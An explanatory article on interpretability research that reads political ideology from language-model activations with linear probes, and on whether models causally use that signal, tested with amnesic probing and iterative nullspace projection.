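# Decodable political ideology and its causal use in language models

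## Reading political ideology from a model's activations

A large language model computes lists of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text it processes. Researchers can often use a linear formula to predict political facts from these numbers, such as where a member of the US Congress falls on a left–right scale or which party the author of a tweet belongs to. Information is decodable when such a formula recovers it on examples that were not used to fit the formula.

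A politician's ideology may be decodable throughout a model's computation without affecting its output. The model makes causal use of this information only if changing the information alone changes the output in the expected way. Researchers test for this by removing or strengthening ideological information in the activations while the model runs. Most of their experiments concern US politics and use open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers set during training.

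### Activations, layers and heads

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, a design that consists of a stack of layers. For each token the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe it as a shared channel: each layer takes the vector in, computes an update and adds the update back. Leaving out a rescaling step, the stream h after layer ℓ is

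hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

where h′ₗ is the stream once the attention update is in. The attention part (Attn) moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each position separately. Because the updates add up, the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers so far have contributed. Information that enters early can persist to the end whether or not a later layer does anything with it.

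Attention is divided into heads that run in parallel. Each head weighs the token positions available to it, gathers a short vector from them and maps the result into the residual stream. Llama-2-7b-chat, a chat model from Meta, has 32 layers of 32 heads each and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so each head's vector has 128 numbers. "Activation" can mean the residual stream after a given layer or the short vector of a single head, and the political studies differ in which they read. Editing one head doesn't change what the other heads in that layer contribute, while editing the stream acts on the sum of their contributions.

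### Linear probes

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that predicts a label from activations while the model stays frozen. For a numerical label y, such as a score on a left–right scale, the prediction is ŷ = θ·x, the activation x multiplied entry by entry with a weight vector θ and summed. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, fit θ by ridge regression, which minimises

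L(θ) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − θ·xᵢ)² + λ‖θ‖²

over the labelled examples i. The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty, and it discourages the probe from fitting accidents of a small sample.

For a label with two values, such as Republican (y = 1) or Democrat (y = 0), the usual choice is logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum into a probability,

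p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

and picks the weights w and the constant b that minimise −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)], a loss that grows when the probe assigns a low probability to the correct party.

In both versions the weight vector has as many entries as the activation, so researchers can treat it as a direction in the same space, called the probe direction. An activation further along this direction gets a higher score. Nearly every method for removing or adding ideology starts from such a direction.

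A probe can also score well for uninteresting reasons. The standard check is a control task, in which researchers retrain the probe on random labels and measure how much its score falls. Barez and colleagues recommend always reporting this check. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a linear probe tests only whether information is linearly decodable, so a low score does not establish that the information is absent.

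### Roll-call scores and party labels

Political probes need a label to predict, and the two in common use are DW-NOMINATE scores and party membership.

DW-NOMINATE derives from roll-call votes. *Read My Lips* (2018), in its account of the work that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began in 1985, explains that these votes became the main basis for measuring lawmakers' ideology because legislatures record and publish them. The method fits a statistical model to a table of each lawmaker's yeas, nays and abstentions on each bill, and assigns every lawmaker a position that predicts those votes. Political scientists usually interpret the position's first dimension as ideology, from -1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. In the slides on their paper, Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that this dimension alone explains 83 percent of the variation in congressional voting.

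DW-NOMINATE summarizes votes, and other measures of ideology do not match it exactly. *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions of Politicians* (2023) found that scores estimated with a language model were better than the first dimension of DW-NOMINATE at predicting people's judgements of how liberal or conservative US senators are. A probe that tracks DW-NOMINATE may therefore be tracking politicians' reputations, which correlate with their votes and which a model could learn from ordinary news text.

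Party membership is a coarser label but far easier to collect in bulk. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by sitting members of Congress from 2016 to 2023, each labeled with its author's party. She ran them through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer Meta model with 32 layers, and trained a logistic probe on the residual stream at every layer. She measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen Republican tweet above a randomly chosen Democratic one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, which Tam chose for her later experiments, it was 0.945, or 0.935 under cross-validation, where the probe predicts tweets outside its training set.

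When Tam asked the same model for the party of each tweet's author, it was right 64.4 percent of the time. She takes the gap between this accuracy and the probe's AUC as a sign that the model uses partisan information implicitly, in framing and tone, without reliably converting it into the right answer. The gap is not enough to support that conclusion, because accuracy and AUC are different measures, as she notes, and the probe had the advantage of training on party labels. Her decoding result does establish that the residual stream contains partisan information.

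### Probing the 116th Congress

Kim and colleagues used the finer label, the DW-NOMINATE score, for all 552 people who had one for the 116th Congress (2019 to 2021). These were 449 members of the House (including delegates and mid-term replacements), 102 senators and the president. For each person, they wrote a prompt that asks for a statement by the named politician and begins the answer with "In 2019, [name] said that". The prompt contains no party, state or policy position, so anything ideological in the activations has to come from what the model has learned to associate with the name.

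They ran the prompts through Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b-instruct and Vicuna-7b, and trained a separate ridge probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in each model. To test a probe, they randomly split the lawmakers in half, trained it on one half, predicted the other, and then swapped the halves. They scored the predictions by Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and true orderings match and 0 when they are unrelated.

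| Model | Best single head | Best nonlinear probe | Shuffled labels | 32 best heads, lawmakers | Same 32 heads, news outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.854 | 0.855 | 0.152 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.140 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 0.861 | 0.872 | 0.156 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

Many heads in the middle layers (roughly 10 to 20) reached about 0.8, so the signal is widespread. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, where linear probes for political concepts began to improve at the fifth layer and performed well from the middle layers on.

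The shuffled-label column shows results for the control task, in which probes are trained on random labels. A single such probe should average zero, but choosing the highest-scoring of 1,024 heads would be expected to give a score of about 0.15, close to the figure observed and far below the real scores. Nonlinear probes, small neural networks with one hidden layer, performed almost no better than linear probes in two models and slightly worse in Mistral. Kim and colleagues take this as support for the view that these models represent ideology linearly.

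DW-NOMINATE scores are public and probably appear in the training data, so they also worried that a probe might be recovering memorised numbers attached to lawmakers' names. Their main answer was to apply the lawmaker probes, without retraining, to news outlets. They prompted the models to write as each of 400 popular US outlets and compared the probes' output with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, whose panels of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning analysts score articles together. Averaging across the 32 heads that had done best on lawmakers, they got correlations of 0.720 to 0.798. News outlets have no roll-call record, so memorised DW-NOMINATE scores cannot explain these correlations.

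The direction fits American politics and party systems that resemble it, but transfers less well to others. On 411 political parties outside the United States, the Llama-2 probes correlated at 0.531 with left–right scores from the Manifesto Project. The correlation varied widely by country, reaching 0.920 in New Zealand and 0.845 in the United Kingdom but weak or even negative elsewhere.

Party alone could account for most of the correlation in the American result. Kim and colleagues report no party-only baseline, but it can be estimated. If the parties are of equal size and every Democrat stands to the left of every Republican, a predictor that outputs only the party has a rank correlation of about 0.87 with the true scores. Probes output a continuous number, though, and one that gets every party right but orders members at random within each party would reach only 0.75. The best heads fall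 between these figures, so they probably pick up some differences within the parties. Within-party correlations would settle the question, but the paper doesn't include them.

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that a probe score means little until one knows its floor, the score that simple features of the text achieve without a language model. He recomputed floors for several well-known probes. One predicts the map coordinates of a place from Llama-2's activations for its name. Counts of short letter sequences in the name alone reached an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for US places, though the published probes still did clearly better overall. Garg did not test political probes. The floor is probably low for Kim and colleagues' prompts, since the spelling of a lawmaker's name is a poor guide to voting. But hashtags, slogans and the names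 of opponents in tweets can reveal a party outright, so a probe's score on tweets should be compared with that of a word-count classifier on the same tweets.

### Whose ideology?

"The model's representation of ideology" could mean its representation of the user's ideology, of its own, or of that of a person it is discussing, and a probe trained on one need not measure the others. For example, a user might mention that she canvasses for Democrats and then ask a chatbot to summarise Senator Rand Paul's view of income tax. The user is presumably a liberal, Paul is a conservative, and the chatbot may have a lean of its own when it discusses tax.

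Lawmaker and tweet probes predict the ideology of a person described in the prompt, or of the author of a text in it, and are trained on labels for politicians. Tam describes her result as showing how models "encode information about their users", but her training data contain no users. Extending the result from a tweet's author to a user may be sound, since the user in an ordinary chat is also an author, but this needs to be tested separately.

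Flattery and tailoring depend on the ideology a model infers for the user. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) found that two models identified people's alignment from forum posts, even posts with no explicit politics, and did better when the researchers pooled many posts per person. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scored what a model inferred about the user separately from how it responded. A scripted user revealed an identity over seven turns, posed a test question, and challenged the answer over two rounds. The user then asked the model to place them on a scale from 0 to 10, which provided the measure of inference.

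There is less evidence from activations about whether models represent the user's politics. Garg re-examined published probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2 activations with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that saw only the words of the conversation reached 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so it is impossible to tell from these scores whether the model represents the user at all. A probe for the user's politics, trained on similar role-plays, would have the same problem.

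Finally, a model has a default stance, the position it takes when nobody has specified one, which researchers usually measure from its output. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) scored models on roll-call votes, court decisions and survey items, then gave five models from different laboratories the opening questions of 1,019 real political conversations. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) separated the default stance from the effect of the user's ideology by first recording each model's stance with no information about the user, then adding a biography. A stated liberal identity moved every model with enough data in the liberal direction, and a conservative identity moved every model the other way. This is good evidence that a user's stated ideology affects the output, but the experiment changed only the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the effect runs through any direction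 that a probe would find.

Some researchers read a model's default stance from its activations with a probe trained on politicians. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), a companion to Tam's paper, took the direction from the congressional tweets and projected the activations for 84 prompts onto it. Some prompts were about contested issues and others about matters such as how to cook a steak. Kim and colleagues did something similar with essays on nine divisive topics. The average probe reading was slightly conservative in all three models: 0.143 for Mistral, 0.054 for Llama-2 and 0.048 for Vicuna. But when the same models wrote short first-person statements on the same topics, GPT-4o judged the statements liberal on average. Its ratings agreed closely with those of a politically balanced human panel. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the prompts differed. However, a zero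 point that suits lawmakers' names may well be off for essays, and a small positive reading is weak evidence of a conservative stance.

Kim and colleagues also pushed activations along their probe directions, which shifted the slant of what the models wrote. This shows the effect of adding a signal, but not whether the models use the signal already there, or whether they use it to portray a named politician, adapt to a user, or take a position of their own.

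## Why a readable ideology signal may go unused

A model can encode the same information in two places but use only one of them to produce its output. A probe relies more on whichever copy is easier to decode, which may not be the one that affects the output. This can happen even in a model with just two activations.

### A model with two activations

Let z be a politician's ideology, +1 for conservative and -1 for liberal, each with probability one half. The model computes two activations from the politician's name:

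x₁ = z

x₂ = z + e

where e is noise drawn from a standard normal distribution, independently of z. The model's output is the sign of x₂, so it answers "conservative" when x₂ is positive and "liberal" when x₂ is negative.

Now fit a linear probe, ẑ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, by least squares. Its error on any one politician is (1 − w₁ − w₂)z − w₂e, which gives an expected squared error of

(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + w₂²

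This reaches its minimum of zero only at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so the probe puts all its weight on x₁ and is always right.

Next, we delete x₁ by setting it to zero for every politician. The output stays the same, because the sign of x₂ does not depend on x₁. The probe therefore gets its perfect accuracy from a number that the model never uses. The model still uses ideology, though, through x₂, which also carries it. If we delete x₂ instead, the output no longer has any connection to z.

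A probe that can read only x₂ does worse. Its best prediction is the sign of x₂, which matches z unless the noise flips it. The chance of a match is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds -1, about 84 percent. The activation that determines the output is therefore the less decodable of the two, so a researcher who chose the activation with the best probe score would choose the wrong one.

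The probe and the output agree 84 percent of the time only because both depend on z. Comparing them would not reveal the mistake, because such high agreement looks like good evidence that one drives the other.

A readable signal can also go unused in real networks because of their structure. Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream through weight matrices. If a direction gives zero when multiplied by every later matrix, information stored along it cannot reach the output. Only attention moves information between tokens, so whatever the last layer adds at an earlier token also cannot affect the prediction at the final one.

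*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports a mismatch between decodability and causal influence in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the activations for image regions containing objects, but those activations had no causal influence on the answer. Activations for the same regions in the middle layers did influence the answer, even though the count was only weakly decodable from them. The paper suggests that by the final layers attention has stopped carrying the count to the position that produces the answer.

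### Reversing a politician's name

The closest political case comes from Nourji's Brown University thesis, *Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026). Nourji first repeated Kim and colleagues' lawmaker experiment on Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, using the same prompt, politicians and probing method. The probes used activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

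Nourji then replaced the request for a political statement with an instruction to output only the politician's name spelled backwards, and trained new probes on activations from this prompt to predict the same DW-NOMINATE scores. The table gives the rank correlation for the best single head in each condition, along with results for the European Parliament.

| Prompt | Llama-2 | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 |
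|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a US politician, 116th Congress | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Reverse the same politician's name | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Reversing "Rand Paul" gives "luaP dnaR" regardless of his politics, so knowing a politician's ideology cannot help a model do this task correctly. Yet the probes' correlations were only 0.08 to 0.20 lower than under the political prompt. The correlations fell to about zero when Nourji shuffled the scores among politicians, so the probes were not simply fitting noise.

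The experiment shows that ideology can be present when the task doesn't need it, but not that the model doesn't use it. Nourji did not remove ideology from the activations to see whether the reversed names changed, and did not report how often the models reversed the names correctly. Language models often struggle with spelling because they process tokens rather than letters. A model that gets a reversal wrong could in principle make mistakes that depend on whose name it is.

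Some of the signal may also reflect gender and ethnicity rather than politics, since first names and surnames hint at both, and both correlate with party in Congress. Nourji suggests adding names of non-politicians as a further control.

Research on how models recall facts probably explains why ideology appears in a spelling task. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in Pythia-2.8B. They build on earlier evidence that early-layer MLPs look up many facts about a subject at once and store them at the last token of its name. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) found related behaviour in Llama-3.1-8B. The MLPs' output at a name pointed more towards words associated with that entity than towards words associated with others.

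Chughtai and colleagues identified attention heads that copy a subject's attributes to the end of the prompt, regardless of the question. On a prompt about Michael Jordan's country, one of these "subject heads" still extracted "basketball". If similar heads copy political attributes, they would bring a politician's ideology to the last token of the reversal prompt, where Nourji's probes read it. This remains a hypothesis, because the subject heads were found on factual prompts and nobody has looked for them in the reversal task.

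Information that a task doesn't need can still affect the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. Subject heads raise the scores of irrelevant attributes, some of which appear among the model's top candidates. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that when models answered questions about images, properties the question had not asked about could be decoded from the final layer's token scores. In the reversal task, ideology might make the word "Republican" slightly more probable without changing what the model writes. A test that compared only the reversed names would miss this effect, but one that compared the probabilities of all tokens could detect it.

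### Members of the European Parliament

Nourji mainly wanted to find out whether the American result extends to Europe. The thesis used 695 members of the fifth European Parliament, which sat from 1999 to 2004. Political scientists had already estimated their left–right scores with a method like DW-NOMINATE's. Nourji changed only the year and the description of the politician in the prompt.

The best heads for European politicians reached correlations of 0.415 to 0.667, well below the American figures. They also generalised less well. Their correlations were 0.075 to 0.169 higher on politicians used for training than on the others, compared with a difference of 0.010 to 0.023 for the 116th Congress. The age of the data is probably not the main reason, since probes for three Congresses from about the same years still reached 0.798 to 0.874. Nourji's other possible explanations include the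 smaller amount of English text about European politicians and a poor fit between Europe's left–right dimension and the American one.

In all three models, the correlation with ideology was weaker when the prompt asked for a political statement by a European than when it asked for an American's name spelled backwards. This suggests that a probe's score depends heavily on what a model has learned about the people named, and that a high score does not reliably indicate that the current task involves politics.

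Nourji also tested whether the same heads were the most predictive in each setting, by computing the rank correlation between the scores of all the heads in a model in one setting and their scores in another. The correlation between the 116th Congress and the European Parliament was 0.85 for Llama-2, 0.92 for Llama-3.1 and 0.88 for Qwen. Correlations between either political setting and the name-reversal control were only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji concludes that the models' structure for political ideology is partly shared across the two legislatures, and that the political prompt adds something beyond recognition of the name.

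Some of the difference from the control could come from the prompts' wording. The two political prompts have nearly identical wording and both end with "said that", while the reversal prompt shares almost none of this. A fairer control would keep the sentence and change only its subject matter. High similarity between rankings also doesn't show that the probe directions match, because two probes can both do well on the same head while giving its 128 numbers quite different weights.

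According to Nourji's thesis, the method establishes that ideology is decodable, "not that models rely on these representations during generation". Nourji proposes steering experiments as a next step.

### The argument from training

A natural objection is that a model wouldn't carry ideology it doesn't use. Training adjusts a model's parameters to improve its predictions, and the model has limited room for information. On this view, it would carry ideology through many layers only if this helped it predict text, so a signal that a probe can read so easily must have a use.

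The argument is somewhat persuasive for politicians' names. The model must have learned during training to associate Rand Paul's name with his politics, probably because that association, or something close to it, helped it predict the next words in text about him. An article that quotes Paul on taxes will continue differently from one that quotes Elizabeth Warren.

The argument is weaker when the text itself reveals ideology, as partisan tweets do. A network can pass on information from its input without having learned to use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed this with small language networks that judged whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, so it didn't help with the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. *What shapes feature representations?*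 (2020) found that training image classifiers made irrelevant features harder to decode than in an untrained network but did not remove them.

A model can also retain information from earlier training that its current task doesn't use. In another experiment, Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still identify the tense of new sentences from one network's activations with 82.8 percent accuracy, compared with 82.9 percent for a network trained on sentences of mixed tense. Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When the researchers started the same type of network from random word vectors, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61 percent, where chance is 50.

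The ideology signal in a chat model might have a similar history. The model learns about politicians by predicting huge amounts of text, and later training turns it into an assistant that can also reverse strings. That later training need not remove what the model learned earlier.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, explain how such information can arise even within a single round of training. A model learns by following the gradient of its loss, which indicates how to change each parameter to reduce the prediction error. For the activation at a given token and layer, they split the gradient into three parts:

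∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(pre-cached) + ∇L(shared)

The direct part comes from the effect of that activation on the next token. The pre-cached part comes from its effect on later tokens through attention. The shared part comes from the paths that bypass the activation. The shared part matters because a transformer applies the same parameters at every position, so a computation that is useful at one position also runs where it isn't needed.

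The researchers tested this on a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the state of squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, though less accurately than the state of relevant squares. The researchers then retrained the model and tracked how much each part of the gradient contributed to these features. For irrelevant squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (95 percent confidence interval -4.69 to 2.74), while the shared contribution (2.93 to 9.91) and the pre-cached contribution were both positive.

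Shared parameters could plausibly explain Nourji's result. The parameters that connect Rand Paul's name with conservatism in a news story also process his name in a spelling exercise. But Rofin and colleagues studied positions within a sequence, in models small enough to retrain, so applying their finding to different tasks in a 7-billion-parameter chat model is an inference. They note that retraining a large language model for this purpose is too expensive.

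A model may also pre-cache information, computing something at one token that is only useful a few tokens later. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), which introduced the term, found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2 but more in larger ones. An ideology signal that is readable at the end of a prompt might therefore have no effect on the next word and still influence the rest of the answer.

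Gradients can also provide more direct evidence that a decodable property matters for prediction. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how strongly the loss responds to small changes along probe directions. If a concept occupies k directions in an activation of d numbers, and π is the share of the squared gradient that lies in those directions, they compute

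log₂[π / (k/d)]

which is zero when the loss is no more sensitive to these directions than to random ones. They subtract the same quantity for a probe trained on random labels, and call the result Concept Energy. In the two-activation model, the gradient has no component along x₁, so this measure would expose the unused copy that the ordinary probe prefers.

Wang and colleagues applied the measure to 12 properties of language, such as parts of speech, but not to any political concepts. They tested two Pythia models at 19 points during training. From the 64th training step onward, Concept Energy was positive in 90 percent of the measurements for the larger model and 87 percent for the smaller. This supports the view that decodable information tends to matter for prediction somewhere. But they warn against citing Concept Energy as evidence that a model uses a concept. The measure averages over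 ordinary text, so a high value for ideology would not show that ideology affects a particular answer, let alone a reversed name.

The argument from training also doesn't identify the direction that a model uses. The model may have predicted text about Rand Paul from his party, his state or the phrases that journalists associate with him. All of these correlate with DW-NOMINATE, and a ridge probe combines whatever correlates with its label into a single direction. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that most of the features closely aligned with a truth probe were not the ones to which the model's answers were most sensitive. The same could be true of ideology, even if the model uses it.

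## Amnesic probing with iterative nullspace projection

A more direct test is to remove ideology from a model's activations and see whether its output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) to study how language models use grammar. They reasoned that if a model relies on a property for some task, it should do the task worse once the property is removed. If its performance barely changes, the property probably contributes little.

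They treat a model as two parts. The first part, h, turns a text x into an activation, and the second part, c, turns the activation into an output:

y = c(h(x))

Amnesic probing edits the activation in between. A function g removes the property, and the second part of the model runs on what is left:

y′ = c(g(h(x)))

The text and the model's parameters are the same in both runs, so any difference between y and y′ comes from the edit. Removing ideology by editing the text would be harder, because ideology rarely depends on a single word. A researcher can delete "Democrat" from a prompt, but a name or a turn of phrase may still reveal the party.

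Ideally, g would remove all information about the property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues approximated this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which removes the information that linear probes can find.

### How INLP works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed INLP to stop classifiers from relying on attributes such as gender and race. For a label with two values, such as left and right, it works as follows:

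1. Train a linear probe to predict the label from the activations. Call its weight vector w.
2. Form the projection matrix P = I − wwᵀ/‖w‖², where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged.
3. Replace each activation x with Px = x − (w·x/‖w‖²)w.
4. Train a new probe on the projected activations. If it still beats chance on held-out texts, return to step 2 with the new weight vector.
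5. Once no probe beats chance, combine the projections into a single matrix and apply it while the model runs.

The nullspace of a probe is the set of activations for which w·x is zero. Step 3 moves each activation to the nearest point in that set. Multiplying the result by w gives w·x − w·x = 0, so the old probe gives every text the same score. "Chance" means the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. Elazar and colleagues stopped iterating when their probe's accuracy came within one percentage point of chance.

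INLP repeats the process because several directions can each carry part of the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues demonstrated this with word vectors. A linear classifier could at first perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female ones. After they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "he" and "she", a new classifier was still right 80.7 percent of the time. Ten passes of INLP reduced accuracy to 54.4 percent, and 35 passes to 49.3 percent. A small neural network could still recover gender from the final vectors with 85.0 percent accuracy, so INLP had removed only the information that a linear classifier could use.

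Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, because the new probe sees only activations from which those directions are missing. If u₁ to uₖ are the weight vectors from k passes, each scaled to length one, the combined projection is

P = I − u₁u₁ᵀ − u₂u₂ᵀ − … − uₖuₖᵀ

This equals the product of the separate projections. In practice, Ravfogel and colleagues compute it from the collected directions because multiplying many matrices accumulates rounding errors.

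A label with more than two values needs a probe with one weight vector per value, and each pass can remove the directions of all these vectors. With 41 grammatical labels, 20 passes can therefore remove up to 820 directions, compared with 20 for left and right.

### Two passes in the two-activation model

The earlier model with two activations, x₁ = z and x₂ = z + e, shows why the number of passes matters. Its output is the sign of x₂, which is ideology (z) plus noise (e).

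The first probe puts all its weight on x₁, so w = (1, 0). Projecting this direction out turns the activation (z, z + e) into (0, z + e). The output does not change for any politician. A researcher who stopped here would conclude that the model does not use ideology.

A second probe, trained on the projected activations, can only use x₂. It is still right 84 percent of the time, so INLP continues. The new direction is (0, 1). Removing it leaves (0, 0) for everyone, so the output now has no connection to ideology.

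One pass therefore tests whether the model depends on a particular direction, while the full procedure tests whether it depends on any of the linearly available information. Barez and colleagues describe amnesic probing as a single projection along a probe's direction. In this model, that would give the wrong answer about ideology as a whole. They caution, though, that unchanged performance does not prove the information is unused, because a model may hold redundant copies of it.

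### Continuous scores

DW-NOMINATE gives each lawmaker a score rather than a class, so the probe has to be a regression, but the projection formula stays the same. If the scores are centred on zero, the probe trained before the projection predicts zero, the average score, for every lawmaker afterwards.

The usual rule is to stop when the probe does no better than guessing the most common label, but a continuous score has no such label. A reasonable replacement is to stop when the probe's held-out predictions correlate with the true scores no better than those of a probe trained on shuffled scores. Splitting lawmakers into liberals and conservatives would allow the usual rule but would discard the differences within each group.

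For regression, INLP may also remove more than it needs to. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, proved that removing one direction is enough to defeat every linear regression. If the rows of a matrix X are the centred activations and y lists the centred scores, that direction is

v = Xᵀy

which is proportional to the covariance between each activation and the score. Once v is gone, nothing in the activations covaries with the score, and the best any linear regression can do is predict the average. INLP starts instead from the best regression's weights, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, which usually point elsewhere.

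In the two-activation model, both activations have the same covariance with ideology, so v is (1, 1). Projecting out v leaves (−e/2, e/2), which is pure noise. This removes the ideology signal in one projection, where INLP needed two, and preserves the noise that INLP deleted. The ridge probes in Kim and colleagues' lawmaker study fall between these two cases, since a larger penalty on the weights turns a ridge probe's direction towards v.

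### The experiments on BERT

Elazar and colleagues tested their method on BERT, a 2018 model that predicts missing words from the words on either side. They removed six grammatical or semantic properties from its final layer, where an activation has 768 numbers, and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it was about 94 percent accurate before any removal.

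| Property removed | Probe accuracy (chance), % | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal, % | After random removal, % | With labels restored, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 (11.4) | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 (31.8) | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 (86.1) | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
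| Start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 (58.5) | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Removing part-of-speech information seriously damaged the model's performance. Removing phrase boundaries did no damage, although a probe could find them with 83 to 85 percent accuracy. Grammatical role had the lowest probe accuracy, but removing it had the largest effect. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero (about 0.09, p = 0.87). Elazar and colleagues concluded that high probe accuracy does not mean a model uses the information later.

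The phrase-boundary result supports this conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the test could have missed a fairly strong relationship. INLP also removed more directions for some properties than for others, and accuracy fell further the more it removed, without exception. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to say which property matters most.

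They also examined which words BERT got wrong, this time hiding each word it had to predict. Removing coarse part-of-speech information cut its accuracy from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 percent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. BERT often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, such as "rotate" for "and". Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, its noun or verb predictions rose from 200 to 3,982. These errors are stronger evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information than a drop in accuracy alone, because they are what one would expect from a model that has lost information about the hidden word's part of speech.

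Hiding the words changed some of the other results. Removing information about phrase ends now reduced accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, while removing random directions reduced it to 57.3 percent. This small effect suggests that a property can matter when a model has to predict a hidden word but not when the word is in the input.

Elazar and colleagues then removed properties at earlier layers. With the words visible, removing coarse part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers reduced the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 percentage points. The later layers recovered most of the linear information, presumably from nonlinear traces or neighbouring words. With the words hidden, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode parts of speech accurately only in the last few layers.

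### Removing random directions

Any large edit can damage a model, even if it removes nothing the model uses. To control for this, Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The experiment provides evidence that the property matters only if INLP does clearly more damage than random removal, since the number of directions removed cannot then explain the effect.

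The random-removal control is hard to interpret when INLP removes nearly all directions. For grammatical role, INLP removed 738 of 768 directions, and accuracy was only five points lower than after random removal. In the version with hidden words, it removed 820 directions, more than the 768 in an activation, and accuracy was 4.67 percent after both INLP and random removal.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties. Fine parts of speech needed more passes than before, which removed 765 directions instead of 585. Random removal then lowered accuracy more than INLP did, to 4.9 percent compared with 14.6 percent. This reversed the original result, so the conclusion about a property can depend on how many passes the researcher runs. Grammatical role also failed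 the control, with accuracy of 8.7 percent after INLP and 4.7 percent after random removal. Only coarse parts of speech passed, with 73.0 percent after INLP and 90.2 percent after random removal, when 240 directions were removed.

Removing random directions is a weak control for INLP when the labels are only left and right. With two classes, INLP removes one direction per pass from a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions. Removing a few random directions from such a large space will rarely affect the output, so the control adds nothing if INLP has no effect and is easy to pass if it has one.

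Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, encountered this with models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used sentence pairs designed so that the right answer depends on two features, each with two or three possible values. INLP brought the accuracy of probes for both features close to chance, but one model's accuracy on the task stayed at about 80 percent. They then removed information about the right answer. The accuracy of a probe for the answer fell from 78 to 41 percent, but the model's own accuracy dropped by less than two points. Another model's accuracy dropped by 17 points after the same removal.

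Rozanova and colleagues suggest that the information was highly redundant and that INLP removed too little of it. The edited activations must still encode the answer in some form, because the model still answers correctly from them. A null result for ideology could have the same explanation, even if linear probes perform at chance after the edit.

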